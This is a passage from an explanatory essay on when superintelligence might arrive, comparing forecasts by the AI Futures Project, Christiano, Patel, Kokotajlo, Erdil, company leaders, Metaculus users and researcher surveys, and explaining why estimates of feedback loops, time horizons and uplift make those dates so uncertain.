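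The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Mowshowitz all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Kokotajlo attaches the same condition to his warnings. They are forecasting how fast the technology could advance, so a pause or a strict law that delayed superintelligence until 2035 would not prove them wrong. Predicting when superintelligence will actually arrive also requires a guess about politics, which would make the date later.

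The events differ as well. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, so it might not be a superintelligence. Top-Expert-Dominating AI nearly fits the usual definition of superintelligence, since it would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Amodei's "powerful AI" is harder to classify. He also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if the geniuses worked well together.

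### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving, and how much of that is due to AI, to calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. This puts the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

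They then used several methods to estimate when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of autonomy | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
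| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these forecasts are simple extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues estimate when AI's research taste would reach the required level if it kept improving at its recent rate, although more automation would presumably bring the date forward. The extrapolation of staff reports also leaves out further automation, but if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, that would make the forecast date earlier. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens.

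The AI Futures Model simulates thousands of possible histories under different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because progress accelerated less steeply in the remaining histories.

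The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on what METR or Anthropic reported about one company over about a year. If AI caused 80% of the increase at both ends of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI's own contribution would be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times:

1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24

1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6

Tadepalli's argument suggests that AI's labour accounts for only 44% of the increase. If so, METR's central estimate of 1.9 implies a speed-up of about 1.4 times. A model matched to 1.4 would presumably produce a later date than one matched to 1.7.

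Another weakness of filtering the simulations is that the surviving histories had a very low probability in the model in August, and some may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but could not reach strong conclusions. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, which do not depend on the model and mostly give dates in the second half of 2027.

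Mowshowitz thinks the new dates move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting to a single report. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. If so, METR's report was less surprising than the AI Futures Project thought, and it should not have changed a well-informed forecaster's dates very much.

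### Christiano, Patel and the example of mathematics

Christiano's forecast concerns AI more powerful than an automated researcher. He sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little hope of competing with or controlling. His one-in-three estimate is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and that forecast covers a period about six weeks longer. The two forecasts are therefore closer than "one in three" and "likely in 2027" suggest.

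Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He thinks automating research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would soon match or beat the best experts in every other field. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and a year later it could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI could improve similarly fast at AI research, because that work also consists largely of well-defined problems with results a company can measure.

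Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is valuable to them mainly if it leads to new theory. An AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model and does not much care why it works. Trying an enormous number of ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields, could be a very good way to find one. Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier because much of what they needed was already known.

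This is a good argument for expecting automated AI research fairly soon, and it fits the finding that most efficiency gains come from many small improvements. But a computer can check a proof almost immediately, while testing a new training method may require a large experiment, so AI research could advance more slowly than mathematics did. Progress in mathematics also doesn't show whether the returns to AI research will stay high once AI does all of it, and Patel's date for superintelligence depends on them staying high for a while.

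### Kokotajlo against Erdil

Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together expecting a debate, but found that they agreed more than he had thought. Both consider an intelligence explosion before 2029 likely enough that governments need a plan for it. Patel put Erdil's estimate at about 20%, while Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly lower probability for a slightly longer period.

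Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the software intelligence explosion. He does not rule out a loop that runs through many orders of magnitude and fits ten years of progress into six months, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability.

Kokotajlo's forecast has two steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data would disappear fairly quickly. Some made-up numbers show how the steps combine. If there is an 80% chance of automated research early enough and a 65% chance that a large explosion follows, the total is:

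0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52

If Erdil also gave the first step an 80% chance, his total of 10–20% would imply only about a 13–25% chance for the second. So the two men could agree about when AI will be able to do AI research and still disagree widely about superintelligence.

They also made checkable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects two large advances: AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the online game shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Mastering unfamiliar games is close to one of Patel's tests of learning ability, and Erdil expects AI to do it thirteen years before his median date for full automation. If AI can beat every game in 2027 but superintelligence has not arrived, that would support Erdil's view that learning quickly is only part of what AI lacks. It would not settle the disagreement, because Kokotajlo allows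 for a delay of a year or two.

Even Erdil's forecast of 2040 is early by historical standards. If he is right, someone who starts secondary school in 2026 could see all human work automated before turning thirty.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he now expects it in two to three years. That points to late 2028 or 2029. A few months earlier, he had said three to five years, give or take one. He sees difficult work left but no insurmountable obstacle. His forecast is for AGI, so superintelligence could come considerably later, though he also expects AI to fit a century of change into ten years.

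Amodei's forecast depends on scaling laws, the regular pattern of models improving as developers give them more computing power. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the pattern continued for only one or two more years, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave this as a reason to slow down but did not use it to predict when superintelligence would arrive.

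Altman said in early December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. The phrase expresses a strong feeling that the singularity is close, but nobody could show that it was wrong because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed threshold that anybody could measure. When the conversation turned to 2029, Altman said he could not make a confident prediction.

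These three men know more about unreleased models than almost anybody else. They also run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, which is a reason to discount what they say, though not entirely. Amodei and Altman both want limits on how fast AI improves, and Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Independent forecasters such as Christiano and Kokotajlo, who see less of the companies' internal data, have given dates at least as early.

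### Forecasts from Metaculus

Metaculus users' median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. The second question is more demanding and includes a physical task, assembling a model car. About 1,900 people had answered it, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A year earlier, the median was June 2033.

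A smaller group of 357 users estimated how long superintelligence would take after weak AGI. Their median was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that leads to:

September 2027 + 28 months = January 2030

Combining the medians puts superintelligence ten months before the first general AI system. This apparent contradiction arises mostly because the forecasts answer different questions. The general system has to handle a physical object, while the count towards superintelligence starts from the weaker system. Different people also answered at different times. Finally, adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total, which is usually later than the sum when both forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

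Metaculus users give about a one-in-four chance that superintelligence arrives within about eight months of weak AGI, and about the same chance that it takes more than 117 months, or nearly ten years. All these forecasts predate METR's November report, and users may have changed them since.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People with dramatic views may be more likely to publish forecasts, but surveys can also reach researchers who would never write an essay about superintelligence. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

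Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the 69-year difference shows how much the answers depend on wording.

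The survey also asked about a version of the intelligence-explosion argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of the respondents thought this argument was at least as likely as not to be broadly correct. In the same team's 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level. Most researchers took the step from AGI to superintelligence seriously, but many thought it might take decades.

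These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents had seen GPT-4 but not reasoning models, and nobody had yet given an AI agent a day's worth of programming work. Several abilities that respondents expected to be years away already exist. The survey is still useful evidence that, before the recent acceleration, belief in an intelligence explosion was common among ordinary AI researchers, not just professional forecasters.

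Researchers were more sceptical in an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method rather than timing, so a respondent could still have expected AGI in five years through some new idea. Developers have also changed their methods since then, for example by relying much more on reinforcement learning. But the result shows that many researchers did not believe the companies were already on a direct path to AGI.

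In a small 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) roughly whether AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace by 2029. The median expert gave this about a 20% chance and the median superforecaster about 8%. METR's own estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was about two times the earlier pace, with three times still plausible. Although this estimate covers only one company, the superforecasters' figure now looks too low.

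The most detailed recent evidence on why researchers disagree comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 people. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven interviewees were current or former research scientists at leading AI companies, nine worked or studied at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

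Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI would first help people write code, then handle parts of a research project on its own, and finally run whole research cycles. One scientist at a leading company thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be close to very good at machine-learning research. Predictions differed on when AI would start running these cycles and how fast they would go. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

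The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that produces exponential growth and eventually needs no human intervention. All but two participants were willing to discuss it as a natural consequence of automating AI research. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others by asking participants to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject. Researchers who consider the idea silly were probably less likely to be asked and less likely to accept, which weakens the result as evidence of a consensus.

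The difference between company and university researchers has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers may know something that outsiders do not, because they use better models and see the results of unpublished experiments. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews do not show how much each explanation contributes. METR's work inside Anthropic somewhat supports the first, because outsiders with access to internal data also found a large acceleration. But that work came a year after the interviews, and the participants' current views are unknown.

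### What forecasters say they do not know

People with very early forecasts are often open about not knowing the date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* that reads "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built". When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ when a forecast has a long tail of later years. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over 2028 to 2060, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably come later. *AI 2027* also calls predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an "impossible task" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war.

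Mowshowitz argues that the date is uncertain whichever model is used, because measurements of past AI progress are noisy and, when growth is accelerating, a small error in the estimated acceleration becomes a large error in the predicted date. He therefore advises people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and to have a plan in case it takes much longer.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several possible paths even for the next few years. Progress up to 2030 could slow down or level off because of a shortage of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. Evidence since the report came out in February 2026 favours acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but does not rule out a later slowdown.

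Other researchers say they do not know how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. Chan and colleagues stress how uncertain the estimates of acceleration are, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence extended past 2100. One company scientist whom Field and colleagues interviewed compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which no outside observer can see past. The scientist expected a self-improving AI but could not picture what would come after it.

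Altman also told his interviewers that it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He expects nanobots and a cure for the common cold, but acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are limited.

In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, "but without much confidence". Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people at all and that "nobody really knows".

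## Why are the estimates so uncertain?

The estimates depend on several quantities that nobody knows well, and changing just one can move the date by years. If the time horizon of AI doubles every seven months instead of every 3.6, AI will reach year-long tasks 21 months later. Assuming a slightly weaker feedback loop can remove the intelligence explosion from a forecast. In surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks has moved the median answer by about 70 years. AI companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing more data, but some of it depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

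### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was when machines would outperform people at every task, but not until 2116 when it was about every occupation.

The later date for occupations is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts and stitches. If machines could do all of these things better and more cheaply, they could do the surgeon's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 respondents put full automation 122 years away.

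Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions produced different answers. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made them more cautious. Some may also have considered how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

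People give different dates for the same question depending on how they have to answer it. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 2057 in the first format and 2040 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and the often-quoted 2047 is partly a result of that choice.

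A more recent dispute concerned the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year forecasting project of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As a commenter explains in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum discussion of the project, the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone who is almost certain that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, because experts disagree even about the present. The institute corrected the wording.

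### Extending a trend

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extending a measured trend. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the number of doublings needed to reach a year-long task is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2

The roughly six doublings needed would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, but about 43 months at the older rate of seven. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how much the rate depends on the period used to measure it.

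| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate of November 2026 | 22 months | October 2028 |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 28 months | March 2029 |
| 185 days | 2024 | 38 months | January 2030 |
| 210 days | The longer record | 43 months | Mid-2030 |

The most recent growth rate is usually the best guide to the next few months, but it may reflect a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can fairly easily increase a small budget item tenfold, but not one that already takes up much of its budget. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, as the doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

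The trend might also speed up or slow down. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, AI would reach a 2,000-hour time horizon in about 17 months and an infinite one after 36. If each took 10% longer, 2,000 hours would be about 29 months away. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that forecasters disagree strongly about this, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

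A larger problem is that nobody knows whether a 2,000-hour horizon would mean that AI could replace researchers. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to automated coding. METR's tasks are self-contained, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that real work is full of overlapping jobs and unwritten context. An AI can write an excellent email, but it struggles to follow up on a conversation it knows nothing about. Epoch AI adds that the measures on which it found acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

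The required horizon could also be much shorter than a year. If one AI can divide a long project into two-day pieces and combine the results, a 27-hour horizon might be nearly enough. Without that ability, even perfect scores on long, tidy tasks might not be enough.

Testing AI models directly on long tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. If the tasks took 2,000 hours each, the total would be 200,000 hours and, at the same hourly cost, more than $60 million. Each attempt would also take a year of full-time work, and the models being tested would be obsolete by then.

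Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate until coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That leads to May 2028. But he considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, and using it moves the date to about May 2030. Anthropic's staff had reported 4, which moves the date to September 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore shift this forecast by more than two and a half years.

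### Close to a tipping point

Small errors in estimating r, the strength of the feedback loop, matter most when r is close to 1, the threshold above which progress keeps accelerating. In the worked example for the Jones model, growth became infinite after about 4.5 years when r was 1.5 and after about nine when r was 1.2. With the same starting values, it would take 32 years at 1.05 and 153 years at 1.01. At 0.99 it would never happen, because progress would gradually slow down. Superintelligence could arrive well before growth became infinite, so these times are not forecasts of its arrival, but they show that an estimate of "about 1" is of little use for forecasting.

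The same problem affects the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each ECI point raises research productivity by about 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration needs about 15%. At 9%, the loop eventually makes progress about 2.4 times as fast, but the speedup would be 4.5 times at 12% and 11 times at 14%. Slightly above 15%, the speedup would have no limit.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows their threshold recalculated for each estimate, with research effort still tripling every year.

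| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of AI development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of AI development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold is below 9%, so the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown much more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort had also grown tenfold in a year, r would be 1 again and the threshold would return to 15%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which combination of figures is right.

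People can accept the same evidence of faster progress and still give very different dates because they assume different things about what happens next. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace. If AI companies now progress twice as fast and stay at that pace, it is five years away. If the pace doubles again every year, it is a little over two years away. Cotra starts from the same doubling of speed and calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

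The cause of the recent acceleration affects what forecasters should conclude from it. Davidson points out that if AI's help did not cause it, something else made research more productive, such as the discovery of better ways to use reinforcement learning. That would be evidence that research effort brings larger returns than people thought. So forecasters who doubt that AI contributed much still have to account for the acceleration, and may have to raise their estimate of r.

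### What only the companies know

AI companies could measure several of these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they most want, and outsiders have almost no data on some of the items.

| What forecasters need | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Current growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates that depend on uncertain training compute after 2024 |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Partial estimates for staff and experiments, none for AI researchers |
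| Number and seniority of researchers | Total staff numbers, which include many people who do no research |
| How well extra researchers can replace extra chips | Inconclusive estimates from past prices and spending |
| Spending on training data | Very little |
| AI's share of technical advances | No overall measure |

A single missing number, such as the computing power used to train a model, can affect a forecast. Outsiders estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing a model's abilities with that computing power. If they think training took three times as much computing power as it really did, they underestimate the model's efficiency by a factor of three, which equals a year of progress at the usual rate. Such errors are likely, since Kaplan reported in December that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

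Researchers would still disagree even if companies published all their evidence. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. For example, a company can record how many experiments its AI ran without knowing how many of those its staff would have run anyway.

The controlled experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would give better evidence about cause and effect. But they would be expensive, and teams racing to finish the next model may not want their resources assigned at random.

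### How good were earlier predictions?

Some famous early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of judges in a short typed conversation. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But famous predictions are not a fair sample of what people believed. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than forty years away.

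*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of past forecasts, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that gaps of fifty years between them were common. More than a third of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range makes the work sound relevant but is too distant for the prediction to be proved wrong soon. The data did not support the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 22% of the predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

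Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. People still repeat this finding, but it comes from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, but their more general reason for doubting experts still holds. People become good at judgments when they make many similar ones and quickly learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Predicting when superintelligence will first arrive doesn't allow this kind of practice, because it can happen only once.

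Recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of progress. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026. He had guided the search, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof has about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain the Lean language and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

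In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some breakthroughs are hard to predict. They distinguished insight from "grind", which is a large amount of routine work. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but they are much worse at predicting insight because nobody knows what the missing idea is. Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of the hypothesis suggested that a proof probably wasn't close. Trends are a reasonable guide to when superintelligence will arrive if it needs only more of the small improvements that have driven AI so far, but they are little help if it depends on someone, or some AI, having a new idea.

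Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast still probably put the 33% score years too late.

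Short-term accuracy does not show whose date for superintelligence is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared those who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later and found no significant difference in accuracy. This makes sense because Lifland and Erdil could predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree about how much work remains after AI has mastered the benchmarks.

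### How one group's forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, so people can see how the dates change. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028. By the end of that year, his median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, was late 2029. The dates then moved earlier.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
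|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The change in November was even larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a more advanced system than an automated coder. In August, Lifland's median for automated coding was January 2030. In November, he expected the more advanced system to arrive more than two years before that date.

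Some revisions followed new measurements, and others were changes of judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites a new version of METR's time horizons and new models that had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

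The group's grading of its own scenario shows that even past progress is hard to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantities that could be measured. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, while scores on a coding benchmark fell well short. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. One of the published graphs also contained an error. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace implied by the group's model.

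Because *AI 2027* places superintelligence 33 months after publication, the grade has a large effect on the date:

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

33 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 37 months, or about May 2028

Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the grade to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was contributing more to research than the scenario had projected for that point, although the chance of such a large acceleration was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Either something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high.

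In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend models over unaided expert judgment. The AI Futures Project's written model at least made it possible to see how surprising the new evidence was, so its experience is not a reason to return to guessing. The model's median was a poor guide, but the full ranges from August were more informative, and they also show how widely three colleagues can differ when they share a model.

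| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The estimates nearly agree about the earliest plausible dates, but their latest dates are forty years apart. One reason the ranges extend so late is that companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which might be possible around 2030, is close to the limit of what the American economy could support. If AGI has not arrived by then, slower growth in computing power would make it less likely to arrive in any given later year.

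### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasters read the same data and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated research was near. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of time horizons. If the tasks used to make that chart turn out to be a bad guide to real research, many apparently separate forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

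Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar answers. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the inputs differ. But the same few people chose the important values for all three, and someone who already expects 2028 may more readily accept an assumption that leads to that date.

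Money may also influence what people say. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the boldest statements about AI are partly motivated by marketing. Company staff may also exaggerate less deliberately, for example out of enthusiasm for a tool they helped build. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but that a constant bias would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. Commercial interest doesn't always lead to early dates, though. Erdil publicly argued for multi-decade timelines while he was a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs.

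People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers on it. After Grace found a mistake in a spreadsheet, Armstrong sorted the old predictions by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers' greater optimism could mean that they understood the subject better, but it could also mean that optimists chose the field and sceptics did something else. A survey can reduce this problem by inviting everyone who has published at certain conferences, although only 21% of those invited in 2016 replied. Small expert panels are more prone to this selection bias. METR (2025) recruited eight experts and ten superforecasters for its pilot study of AI acceleration,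 so one or two different recruits could have moved the medians noticeably.

### What more data could settle

Better data could narrow the estimates that depend on the present state of AI. Companies could measure current uplift more carefully, which would remove much of the 2.5-year spread in the uplift forecast. They could publish training compute to let outsiders calculate efficiency growth and place the 15% threshold more accurately. Evaluators could use longer and messier tasks to test whether time horizons predict success in real research.

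Nobody can measure in advance how research will progress after full automation. No company has yet run millions of automated researchers on a fixed supply of chips, so estimates of r come from periods when people did most of the work and computing power kept growing. Companies will get evidence about the later stages only as they automate more of the research, possibly too late to help forecasters much.

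The timing also depends on what people choose to do. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, including a factor of 2.5 from rising spending on hardware. If companies stopped increasing their spending, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year, and a ten-thousandfold gain would take about six years instead of four. Investors and voters can therefore move the date by years without any change in the technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

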